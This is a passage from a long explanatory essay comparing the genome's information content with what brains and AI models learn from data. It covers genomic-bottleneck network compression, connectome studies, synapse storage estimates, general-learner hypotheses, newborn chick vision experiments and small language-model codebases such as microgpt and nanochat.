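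These ratios depend partly on how many unnecessary weights the large networks had. Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. For MNIST, a classifier with no middle layer and 7,850 parameters gets about 92%. The small networks have a quarter as many parameters as that classifier, which is still impressive but far less than a 322-fold reduction. The ratios also leave out the design of the large network, which can include wiring rules supplied by people. For CIFAR-10, for example, the researchers used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

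All the ratios are far below the mismatch between genome and brain. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* quotes Koulakov as saying that the cortex can hold about 280 terabytes, which implies a 400,000-fold compression that technology "cannot yet match". But the compression ratio is a misleading target, because a rule for a random network of the same size would achieve far more than 400,000-fold compression and produce nothing useful. The hard part is finding a short rule that produces a working network.

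The method could in principle handle very large networks. For 10^11 neurons, each label needs only 37 binary digits, so the smallest possible g-network grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Methods that store a separate set of numbers for each neuron need storage that grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons. However, a g-network of the minimum size could only tell the neurons apart. It would have to be larger to encode a particular ability, and how much larger depends on the ability.

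### Whether compression improves learning

Zador had suggested that the bottleneck might be an advantage, because a genome too small to store every detail might keep only wiring that is useful in many situations, which would help the animal learn new things faster. He took the fact that some animals have genomes many times larger than ours as a sign of this advantage. This is weak evidence, because giant genomes consist mostly of repetitive DNA that has accumulated, so their size does not show that an animal could easily maintain more functional DNA.

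In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the compressed network started well ahead of a random one, but it then improved no faster than a random network that had reached the same score. The researchers had expected a benefit for learning and wrote that this result surprised them.

Transfer from MNIST failed. The researchers trained the network generated for handwritten digits on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing in the same format. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers suspected that MNIST was too simple a task to require any general knowledge about images.

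Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked better. Starting from an ordinary trained network reduced training from about 20 passes through the images to one. Starting from a generated network was equally effective, although it transferred 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the generated version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. But transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The first layers of an image network tend to detect simple features useful for any picture, such as edges, while the last layers depend on the particular categories.

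In HalfCheetah, compression also seemed to discourage odd solutions. Networks that learned from scratch often moved by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while the generated ones ran normally. When gravity was increased by half, the generated networks performed badly at first but recovered much faster than uncompressed ones. Compression can therefore favour general solutions, but not reliably, and its main benefit on the original task was better performance at the start.

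### Gradient descent in place of evolution

Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, the standard method in AI, which calculates how each parameter affects the error and adjusts them all to reduce it. Evolution works without this calculation, by keeping random changes that help.

Their method also passes on what the large network has learned, because the small networks copy its trained weights. This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit traits that a parent acquired during its life, and animals' genomes do not work this way. The researchers acknowledged that it was unrealistic but argued that natural selection can have a similar result through the Baldwin effect. If learning a skill quickly helps animals survive, selection favours those born with part of the skill, and over many generations the whole skill can become inborn.

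The experiments therefore show that short descriptions of capable networks exist and that gradient descent can find them, but not how easily evolution could find them.

Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass came closer to the biological process in 2022. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), they used evolutionary search to set the probabilities that neurons of different types connect to each other. The resulting networks could perform basic computations and control movement without learning. The genome here is a table of probabilities, and its size depends on the number of cell types, not the number of neurons. Marcus wrote that the brain may have as many as 10,000 types of neuron. A table covering every pair of types, with 5 bits for each probability, would take about 62 megabytes, the same as the entire functional genome. A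 real brain could need a far smaller table, since most types never come into contact and similar types can share rules.

More recently, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the bottleneck to only part of a network in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They built networks from copies of a single module with 20 to 80 neurons. In one task, the network had to report whether the last few digits in a stream of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. Each time it succeeded, they added a copy of the module to handle a sequence one digit longer.

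Hamidi and colleagues used identical modules but had to vary the connections between them, because their earlier work had found that copying the same connections from one pair of modules to the next did not work. With 80 neurons per module, each new link between modules has 6,400 weights, so training them directly adds that many parameters per link. Instead, they had a small network generate the weights from the index numbers of the two neurons and the module. The number of trained parameters then hardly changed as the sequences got longer.

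This bears on Kurzweil's argument from repeated modules, which depended on his claim that the wiring between modules is redundant. Directly trained connections in these networks showed no similarity from one module to the next, while the generated ones were very similar, and both kinds solved the task. So a working network whose connections look irregular may have a regular version that works as well. The generated connections also withstood random disturbance better when the modules were small. But the researchers still used gradient descent and trained the outputs separately, so these networks could not perform the task from the start.

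### Compressing mapped brains

All these experiments start with artificial networks, which researchers can train to have weights that compress well. A connectome, a complete map of an animal's wiring, records what evolution and experience produced, so researchers can't adjust it to compress better.

*A Functional Preservation Score for Auditing Connectome Operations* (2026) describes an attempt to compress the *C. elegans* connectome and measure how well a simulation of the worm's motor neurons still works. Storing all the connection strengths on the same 4-bit scale rounded at least 73% of them to zero, because a few very strong connections stretched the scale. Using more precision for some connections than for others reduced this to 27%. This also seemed to preserve the worm's motor output better, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers modelled the neurons differently, and they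 withdrew that claim. They compressed the list of connections without looking for rules that could generate it.

In the 2025 fruit fly study, researchers came closer to looking for rules. They trained a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that Mitchell and Cheney compared the genome to, to describe samples of the fly's wiring with a few numbers. They could then adjust the numbers to generate new wiring with particular features. Even if the generated circuit closely resembles a fly's brain statistically, it might not work like one.

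*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) tests how much the exact connections matter. The researchers built a model of the fly's visual system from its measured wiring, without training the connections, and compared it with randomly shuffled versions. Some shuffled versions were more accurate than the real wiring, but they had many more long connections, which would need more space and energy in a fly. Versions that kept the total amount of wiring and the distribution of connection lengths the same always did slightly worse than the real wiring. On this test, a random network that followed a few statistical rules therefore achieved most of the real wiring's performance without information about which particular neurons connect. The model's neurons were deliberately simple, and a more demanding test might show a larger difference.

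## How much a brain takes from experience

Kurzweil granted that a mature brain holds far more information than its genome does, and claimed only that the design of the system that learns is compact. His claim is most useful to an engineer if the brain is largely a general learner that acquires most of its abilities from experience. The design of a brain with thousands of specialised inborn parts might also fit into 62 MB, but an engineer would have to work out each part separately.

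### Ordinary conditions, chance and the content of one life

Besides what its genome and the egg provide, a growing brain gets information from conditions that any normal environment supplies, from chance, and from experiences specific to the individual.

Young kittens need light in both eyes to develop normal vision, but almost any lit room provides it. In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that they had closed one eye of newborn kittens for two to three months. When they reopened it, the kittens behaved as if blind in that eye, and nearly all the neurons they recorded in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for months had no such effect. Hubel and Wiesel also found that some neurons in kittens with no visual experience already responded to edges at particular angles, so the cortex had begun to organise itself before the eyes opened.

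Chance makes genetically identical animals differ. In 2020 Gerit Linneweber, Hiesinger and colleagues studied fruit flies from inbred strains as they walked back and forth between two black stripes. Some flies walked much straighter than others, and kept this habit for life. The straighter walkers tended to have a larger difference in wiring between the left and right sides of their visual systems. Their offspring did not inherit the habit, so it came from chance differences in development.

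Small accidents can also lead to different experiences. In 2013 Julia Freund and colleagues studied 40 genetically identical mice that lived together for three months in one large enclosure. Over time the mice differed more and more in how widely they explored, and those that roamed most had grown the most new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation.

London taxi drivers' knowledge of the city is an example of content specific to one life. Trainees spend three or four years learning the layout of about 25,000 streets. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire followed 79 trainees and reported in 2011 that the back of the hippocampus had grown in the 39 who qualified, but not in those who failed. No general condition or random process could have produced a map of London in their brains, and they could have learned Paris instead. An engineer would need data only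 for this kind of content.

### Storage capacity and sensory input

Researchers can estimate how much a synapse stores from its size, since larger synapses are generally stronger. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Sejnowski and colleagues reconstructed a tiny piece of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images and looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size. The pairs matched closely, although sizes across the whole sample varied about 60-fold. Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes fit in this range, which would let a synapse store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

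The figure depends on the region and the method. In 2018 the group estimated 2.7 bits per synapse in another part of the hippocampus, rising to 3.7 after strong stimulation. In 2024 they applied a different calculation to the original region and got between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

If human synapses are similar, 10^14 of them can hold between 34 and 59 terabytes, roughly 500,000 to a million times the size of the functional genome. This counts only synapse strengths, and a brain may also store information in which neurons connect.

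Sensory input is larger still. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals from the guinea pig retina and extrapolated to about 10 million bits per second for a human eye. A child who is awake for 14 hours a day accumulates about 330 million waking seconds by age 18. At Koch's rate, each eye would have sent about 410 terabytes by then, seven times the higher estimate of what the synapses can hold. Even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, according to *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026), long enough for each eye to send 5 terabytes.

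But storage capacity is not the same as useful learned content. Random numbers can fill a hard disk as completely as a library can. Synapses have sizes before any learning, and many may store the same fact. Most of what the eyes send is also repetitive, as when someone sees the same wall for an hour.

Tests of what people know give far smaller figures. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated, from how quickly people take in and forget words and pictures, that an adult remembers about a billion bits, or 125 MB. In 2019 Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that learning a language requires about 1.5 MB, nearly all of it for the meanings of words. These figures probably understate the total a brain learns, because they leave out most of the knowledge needed for seeing or walking, which is hard to test with questions. The useful content of an adult brain could be anywhere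 from about twice to a million times the size of the functional genome.

### One kind of cortex, many uses

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the neocortex perform the same basic operation, and that they do different jobs because their inputs and outputs differ. He proposed this because the tissue looks similar everywhere, with much the same cell types in much the same layers.

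Areas of the cortex are similar but not identical. Most of the neocortex has six layers, though the visual cortex of primates has more, and older parts of the cortex have as few as three. Researchers can distinguish 180 areas in each hemisphere. Byrnes regards such differences as settings of a single learning algorithm. He points out that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. Two unrelated algorithms could not shade into each other this way. For example, a program that sorts lists cannot turn into one that solves logic puzzles through small changes that each leave it useful.

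Similar tissue could still contain different inborn programs, just as identical memory chips can ship with different software. Rewiring experiments test for such programs more directly. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur reported that they had operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, and formed a map of those angles like the one in visual cortex, though less orderly.

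A companion study tested whether the animals could use this tissue to see. The researchers trained ferrets to respond in one way to sounds and in another to lights, then showed them a light in a position that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for light, even though the signal had gone to the auditory cortex.

Blind people provide similar evidence. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of people blind from an early age while they read Braille. The pulses caused reading errors, so the visual cortex was helping these people read by touch.

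In these cases the input determined much of what the cortex did. But they involved only the senses of sight, hearing and touch, and the rewired cortex processed vision less well than normal visual cortex does. No comparable experiment has tested whether an area of cortex can take over language or planning in an animal that never had either.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, used evidence of this kind in 2015 to argue that the brain is a "universal learning machine". Such a machine starts with a rough architecture, an initial system of rewards and a general method of learning. Cannell thought a brain also has a small library of simple inborn circuits, and that it learns every other significant mental skill. For example, infants have basic taste detectors and simple preferences. Feedback from digestion and mood later refines these,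 and some adults come to enjoy coffee.

He was arguing against evolved modularity, the view of evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind consists largely of specialised inborn mechanisms. Like Kurzweil, he thought large brain regions grow by repeating a simple pattern, so he saw no reason why the main visual area, with about 200 million neurons, would need more design than a much smaller region.

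Cannell later compared about 10^15 bits of storage in the synapses with about 10^9 bits in the genome, and drew the stronger conclusion that most of the mind's complexity must be learned. This inference repeats Ehrlich's mistake of ignoring wiring rules and chance. The ferret experiments are much better evidence for Cannell's view than the size of the genome is.

### Learning from scratch

Byrnes's version of the hypothesis is more specific about which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He says a part does so if its output at first helps the animal no more than random output would, and becomes useful only through learning. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns this way, including the cortex and the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions), which together make up about 80%, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. The brainstem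 and the hypothalamus, a small region that controls hunger, thirst and hormones, do not learn from scratch. They supply reflexes and drives, including the signals that guide what the rest of the brain learns.

Even if much of the brain learns from scratch, the genome still has to specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. Byrnes notes that a brain with 50,000 areas, each using a different learning algorithm, would still meet his definition of learning from scratch, although he doubts that the brain is like that. The genome may also determine what an area learns. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but contains no instructions for singing one. The bird learns by trial and error to produce a song that its brainstem recognises as good.

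Part of his evidence comes from tiny neurons called granule cells, of which the cerebellum has about 50 billion. They mix incoming signals in many different combinations, so that later neurons can use whichever combinations prove useful. If the mixing is random at small scales, as he believes, later neurons can't be wired in advance for what any granule cell's signal means, and have to learn it.

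Byrnes argues partly from the size of the genome, which is too small to list these connections but could still hold a short rule for generating them. His better evidence is that genetically identical fruit flies differ in how similar cells are wired. He is not sure whether this holds for vertebrates.

In the comments below the post, one reader argued that the cortex is not wired at random. Neighbouring cells in its input layer respond to similar things, and their connections to the next layer follow a pattern. The reader also doubted that evolution would leave the cortex without a head start, since visual edges have existed for as long as eyes have. These points make Byrnes's argument from random mixing more convincing for the cerebellum than for the cortex.

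He is unsure how many neuroscientists would agree with him, since few ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He lists the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter and the psychologist Steven Pinker as a likely opponent. He also complains that Zador, in his 2019 paper, treats the brain as a whole and does not consider that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely in how much they learn.

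### Why Byrnes puts more weight on this than on genome size

The size of the genome limits the total length of the brain's inborn design, but does not show how much of that design an engineer can ignore. If most of the brain learns from scratch, an engineer interested in intelligence mainly needs the learning algorithms, which are much simpler than what they produce. For example, a trained neural network is enormously complex inside, but nobody had to design that complexity.

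Byrnes also argues that the algorithms must be fairly simple because people have managed to learn subjects such as quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in our ancestors' lives. An algorithm that can discover it must rely on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that "things are often composed of other things". He cannot see how a complicated collection of special-purpose tricks could do the same.

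This is a good reason to think that evolution did not tailor the learner to its ancestral tasks alone, but it does not show that the learner is short. Physicists may reuse inborn abilities that evolved for space, number and language, and those abilities could take a lot of design. Physics also took many people centuries to develop, each learning from the last, so it does not show what one brain's algorithm can do alone. Byrnes's arguments would support a stronger conclusion than genome size does, and one much more useful to an engineer, but their evidence is less firm because they depend on disputed claims about the cortex.

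### Objections to a general learner

Brain areas specialise in the same places in almost everyone, which is surprising if the cortex can learn anything anywhere. Cannell replied that location explains much of this, because the area that receives signals from the eyes becomes visual. Evidence from reading supports his view. Literate people use nearly the same patch of the left hemisphere to recognise words, even though writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a reading area.

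Faces are a more difficult case. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the face-selective areas that other monkeys have. In 2020, however, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that people blind from birth had a face-selective area in the usual place that responded when they touched models of faces. Most likely, inborn long-range connections make one location suitable for faces, and the brain learns what faces look like from experience.

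Damage to one area can also remove a single ability, such as recognising faces. This could happen even if the brain were a general learner, because the damage would destroy any skill stored there. But if the cortex is general, other areas should be able to relearn the skill, at least early in life. Sometimes they do. Elissa Newport and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who had a left-hemisphere stroke around birth had developed good language in the right hemisphere. But in 2000 Martha Farah and colleagues described a boy whose brain was damaged when he was one day old. At 16 he still could not recognise faces, although he was much better with objects. Some areas evidently have inborn advantages that others cannot fully replace.

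Critics also point out that psychological traits are heritable. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined nearly fifty years of twin studies and found an average heritability of 49% across all the traits studied. Heritability is the share of the variation between people that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how much of a trait is inborn. For example, nearly everyone has ten fingers by inborn design, but the heritability of finger number is low because most exceptions result from accidents.

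A general learner can have heritable settings. Someone born more curious may read more and end up knowing more, just as a tall child is more likely to become good at basketball. Two people's genomes differ by only a few megabytes, so that must be enough for all the heritable differences between them. These differences may still matter greatly. The hypothesis of a general learner does not explain in any detail why, for example, schizophrenia runs in families and usually begins in early adulthood.

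Some abilities are present at birth, before there has been much time to learn. In any such case, Byrnes asks whether the ability is real. Many psychologists believed that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, but others found that flashing lights and bursts of music produce the same response. He also asks whether the baby has already learned the ability, perhaps in the womb, and which part of the brain controls it. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and makes them run. Reviews he cites from 1991 and 2023 conclude that the cortex controls little of a newborn's movement.

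This reply makes newborn abilities compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch, but it doesn't show that the brain needs less inborn design. The brainstem could make up little of the brain's volume and still account for much of the genome's description of the brain.

### Chicks and transformers with the same views

Newborn chicks are well suited to testing what a brain can learn from limited experience, because they can walk on their first day and need no parents. An experimenter can hatch them in darkness and then control everything they see. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) notes that chicks raised with a single object can separate it from its background, recognise it from new angles and remember it when it is out of sight.

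Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, asked whether a general-purpose neural network could learn as much as newborn chicks from the same views. The chick results came from an earlier experiment. Each chick spent its first week alone in a chamber where screens showed one virtual object turning through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see, a process called imprinting, and stay close to it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle and another showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar one. Turning an object could change its image more than swapping it for the other object did, so the chicks could not succeed by matching pictures. They recognised their object from all 11 new ranges of angles.

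The researchers then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual chick moved around in it and recorded 80,000 small images in each of the four rearing conditions, at ten per second. The researchers used these images to train vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. Unlike the convolutional networks that engineers often use for images, these transformers have no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

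Nobody told the networks what the images contained. They learned to give similar internal descriptions to images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other, by minimising

loss(*t*) = −log { [exp(*s*(*t*, *t*+1)/τ) + exp(*s*(*t*, *t*+2)/τ)] / Σ exp(*s*(*t*, *k*)/τ) }.

Here *s*(*t*, *k*) is the similarity between the network's descriptions of images *t* and *k*, the sum covers the other images *k* in the same training batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. The loss is small when image *t* resembles the next two images much more than it resembles the rest. Images of an object from slightly different angles usually appear close together in the sequence, so a network that minimises this loss tends to group different views of one object together.

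To test the networks, Pandey and colleagues froze them and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart using the networks' descriptions. With labelled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, networks with three, six or nine layers matched or outperformed the chicks on the remaining range. A single-layer network did worse. When the classifier had labelled images from only one range, the networks still matched the chicks on the other 11. Untrained networks did worst, and performance rose as the number of training images increased from 1,250 to 10,000 and then 80,000. A convolutional network beat the main type of transformer by 7.3%, so a built-in preference for local patterns may help, but it was not necessary.

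However, the networks had an important advantage, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, while a chick had seen only one object, from one range of angles, without labels. A version with no labels at any stage scored significantly above chance, which is a much weaker result than matching the chicks.

It is also unclear whether the chicks or the networks had more data. The 80,000 images cover about two and a quarter hours, but each network went through them 100 times. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day if it learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds and sleeps half the time. At that rate, a chick would see about 3 million in a week. Even a bare chamber provides a great deal of data, so the experiment weakens the claim that animals learn to see from very little. It also supports the idea that a general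 learner can acquire this ability, though the networks did not have to move around, choose what to look at or become attached to anything.

The same team later studied learning before birth in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026). The developing retina produces waves of activity before an animal can see. The team trained transformers on up to 160,000 images from a simulation of these waves, with settings for chicks. The early layers became sensitive to the angles of lines and the later layers to the shapes of objects, and each layer responded to a wider part of the image than the one before. Newborn visual systems have all three features, none of which appeared in untrained transformers.

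This could explain why animals that have never seen anything have edge-sensitive neurons, since the cortex could have learned from the waves. But Pandey and colleagues go too far in presenting it as development without any instruction from genes, because the waves, like those Hiesinger described, are part of the genetic program. The result shows how a short inborn recipe could use a general learner to build specific circuits.

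Object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when out of sight, is harder to attribute to experience. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised chicks with one virtual object for four days and then had it move behind one of two screens. *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (Byrnes, 2024) reports that all eight chicks that had never seen anything hidden stayed closer to the correct screen for at least the first 30 seconds.

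In a second experiment, four chicks saw thousands of events in which the object disappeared behind a screen and was still there when the screen dropped. Four others saw the object turn up behind the wrong screen. Both groups later went to the screen where the object had disappeared, with no difference between them. With only four chicks in each group, a small effect of experience could have gone unnoticed, but if the chicks had simply adapted to what they saw, the two groups should have behaved very differently.

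Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching. It could be a strong inductive bias (a built-in preference for some patterns over others) or something the brain learned from retinal waves. Byrnes suggests instead that a brainstem structure tracks where something interesting was last seen, without any learning algorithm. Rats with their entire cortex removed can still swim to a platform they can see, so structures outside the cortex can guide an animal towards a visible target. The chick experiment recorded only where the birds stood, so it does not show which part of the brain guided them.

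## Short code and large data: the comparison with AI systems

The vision transformers that Pandey and colleagues compared with newborn chicks started as a short program and a set of random numbers, and learned everything else from images. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start the same way and learn from text. In both cases, a short specification of a learner and rich data produce a system that can be far larger than the specification. Kurzweil described the brain in the same way, with the genome as the specification and a lifetime's experience as the data.

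### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, proposed building such a system before anyone knew the structure of DNA. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to program a machine for the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that the machine would need no more than 10^9 bits of storage, or 125 MB. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could fill that much storage in fifty years if they threw nothing away:

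60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9.

He wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer could write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In his scheme, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to correct it.

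Turing's mechanism is inborn design, and his blank sheets are room for learned content. He hoped the mechanism was small but had no evidence that it was, and he admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. The genome provides the limit he lacked, but it would not have justified his hope, because 62 MB of functional DNA is half of what he allowed for the entire adult machine. He also left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logic.

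Two of his other guesses now look wrong. He assumed the machine would need about as much education as a human child, and he thought the computers of 1950 were probably already fast enough.

### Sutton's case for general methods

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that computing speed was central to progress in AI. He wrote that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs and made short-term gains, but were then overtaken by general methods that could use more computation. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go programs succeeded twenty years later with search and learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that had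 less built-in knowledge and used more computation.

Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that engineers should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". His proposal is close to the simplest version of Turing's child machine, but he had seventy years of results to support it.

His cases come from fields where it is easy to tell which program did better, and even there the winners kept some built-in assumptions, such as the convolution he noted in modern vision networks. The history is good evidence that hand-built knowledge loses its value as computation gets cheaper. It doesn't show how little code a successful learner needs, since a general method could still require a lot.

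### A complete learner in 200 lines

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has spent years trying to find out how little code a language model needs. In February 2026, he published *microgpt*, a 200-line program that trains and runs a tiny language model without any outside library. The model learns to invent first names.

1. Take a name from a file of 32,033 names and turn each letter into a number. A 27th number marks where a name begins and ends.
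2. Feed the numbers to the network one at a time. At each step, the network calculates a probability for every symbol that could come next.
3. Calculate the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the symbol that actually came next.
4. Work backwards through the whole calculation, using the chain rule from calculus, to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss.
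5. Adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and move on to the next name.

The loss starts at about 3.3, which is −log(1/27), the value for guessing at random among 27 symbols. After 1,000 names it is about 2.37, equivalent to choosing among 11 equally likely symbols (e^2.37 ≈ 11), and the network produces names such as "kamon" and "vialan". The DNA compressors of Sousa and colleagues minimise the same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm, because predicting a sequence well and compressing it well are the same task.

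The network's code contains no rules about names. Karpathy points out that the same code will learn to produce city names or short poems if given a file of those instead, much as the child in Lyon would have learned Japanese if raised in Osaka.

At this scale, the trained network's 4,192 parameters take up 8 kilobytes at two bytes each, about as much as the program's 200 lines of code. The network becomes much larger than the program only when someone raises the settings. Going from 1 layer to 100 adds two characters to the program and makes most of the network a hundred times larger.

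Making the network larger therefore takes little extra code, just as making a randomly wired brain larger takes little extra genetic information. The program needs data to turn the network's random starting numbers into a skill.

### Code, weights and data side by side

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a fuller example, with everything needed to make a small chatbot. It prepares the text, trains a model to predict it, trains the model further on conversations, tests it and provides a web page for talking to it. The code is 8,304 lines long, or 333,989 characters. Karpathy used it to train a model on 38 billion tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, in about 33 hours and for about $800. The model, which he put online, has 1.9 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 3.8 gigabytes, about 11,000 times as much as the code.

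It is a weak chatbot. Karpathy wrote that it outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but falls far short of GPT-5, and he compared its mistakes to a child's. A $100 version scored 31.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, and solved fewer than 8% of a set of school maths problems. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, described a sample conversation with a model of this kind as "almost coherent".

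Much larger models with a very similar core write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems. One example is Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 for anyone to download. It has a trillion parameters, stored at about a byte each, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

| | Specification | Finished system | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 lines, about 8 KB | 4,192 parameters, 8 KB | 1,000 names, about 7 KB |
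| nanochat | 8,304 lines, 334 KB | 1.9 billion parameters, 3.8 GB | 38 billion tokens, about 180 GB |
| Kimi K2 | training code not public | 1 trillion parameters, about 1 TB | 15.5 trillion tokens, about 75 TB |
| Human | functional DNA, 62 MB | synapse strengths, 34 to 59 TB | about 410 TB through each eye by age 18; at most 84 million words by age 12, about 0.5 GB |

KB means thousands of bytes, GB billions and TB trillions. The conversion from tokens to bytes uses nanochat's average of 4.8 characters per token. The word count uses an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes from BabyLM, a contest to train language models on the amount of language a child hears.

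The sizes of the finished systems are capacities, not amounts of useful content. With that caution, the inequality for an adult brain has a close counterpart:

K(trained network) ≤ code + decoder + training data + random numbers.

Engineers can measure nearly every term for nanochat, which nobody can yet do for a brain. The random numbers add almost no information, because a short formula generates them from a starting value. The code is about half a million times smaller than the data. So unless the decoder contains a great deal of information about language, nearly all the specific information in the network came from its training text.

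### Whether training corresponds to a lifetime or to evolution

The table compares training to growing up. Zador rejected that comparison in 2019. He argued that most of what makes an animal competent is already in its genome, so training an artificial network resembles evolution at least as much as learning, and "supervised evolution" would be just as accurate a name for it. On this view, the training data corresponds to the experience of many generations of ancestors.

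Karpathy said something similar to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He described pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, as a crude but practical substitute for evolution, because it produces a starting point from which other kinds of learning can work. But he thought pre-training does two separate things, filling the model with facts and developing general methods for solving problems, and he suspected that models would be better off with fewer of the facts.

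Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, was more doubtful a month later. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said he did not think pre-training had any human counterpart, though it "tries to play the role of both" childhood and evolution. He said that by age 15, a person has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

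Sutskever also thought that evolution might supply something pre-training misses. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions might do what a value function does in AI, which is to give a running estimate of how well things are going, long before the final result. He thought emotions might be simple enough to map completely. If so, a very important part of our inborn design could have a short description.

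Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, developed this idea further in Patel's December 2025 interview, *Adam Marblestone*. In microgpt, a few lines define the loss, which stays the same throughout training. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many loss functions, which apply to different areas and switch on at different stages of development. He compared them to a lot of Python code that generates a curriculum.

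He then used a theory from Byrnes to explain how inborn goals can apply to things our ancestors never encountered. In this theory, a crude circuit below the cortex makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Another part of the brain, perhaps the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing at that moment. The cortex represents words and ideas as well as sights, so eventually the word "spider" can set off the reaction. The genome would need to specify only the crude circuit and a way of training a predictor for it. In Patel's interview, Marblestone called the theory speculative and said that nobody knows what the cortex's learning is for in this technical sense.

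The table's figures show that training is not simply equivalent to evolution. Functional DNA gives a newborn at most about 62 MB, while Kimi K2's parameters have room for about 16,000 times as much. The parameters also store facts, such as the names of cities, that no genome contains. Training is not simply equivalent to a lifetime of learning either, because a new network starts from random numbers, while a colt is born almost ready to walk. Sutskever's description seems the most accurate of the four, because training has to cover what is learned in a lifetime and also make up for whatever evolution would have built in.

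Nanochat learns from far more language than a child hears, so its 334 KB of code suggests that large amounts of data can take the place of inborn design. If it had learned to talk from only as much language as a child hears, its short code would suggest something stronger, that most of the brain's 62 MB has nothing to do with learning. Nobody has shown that a child's brain could manage with as little design as nanochat has.

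### The software and hardware underneath

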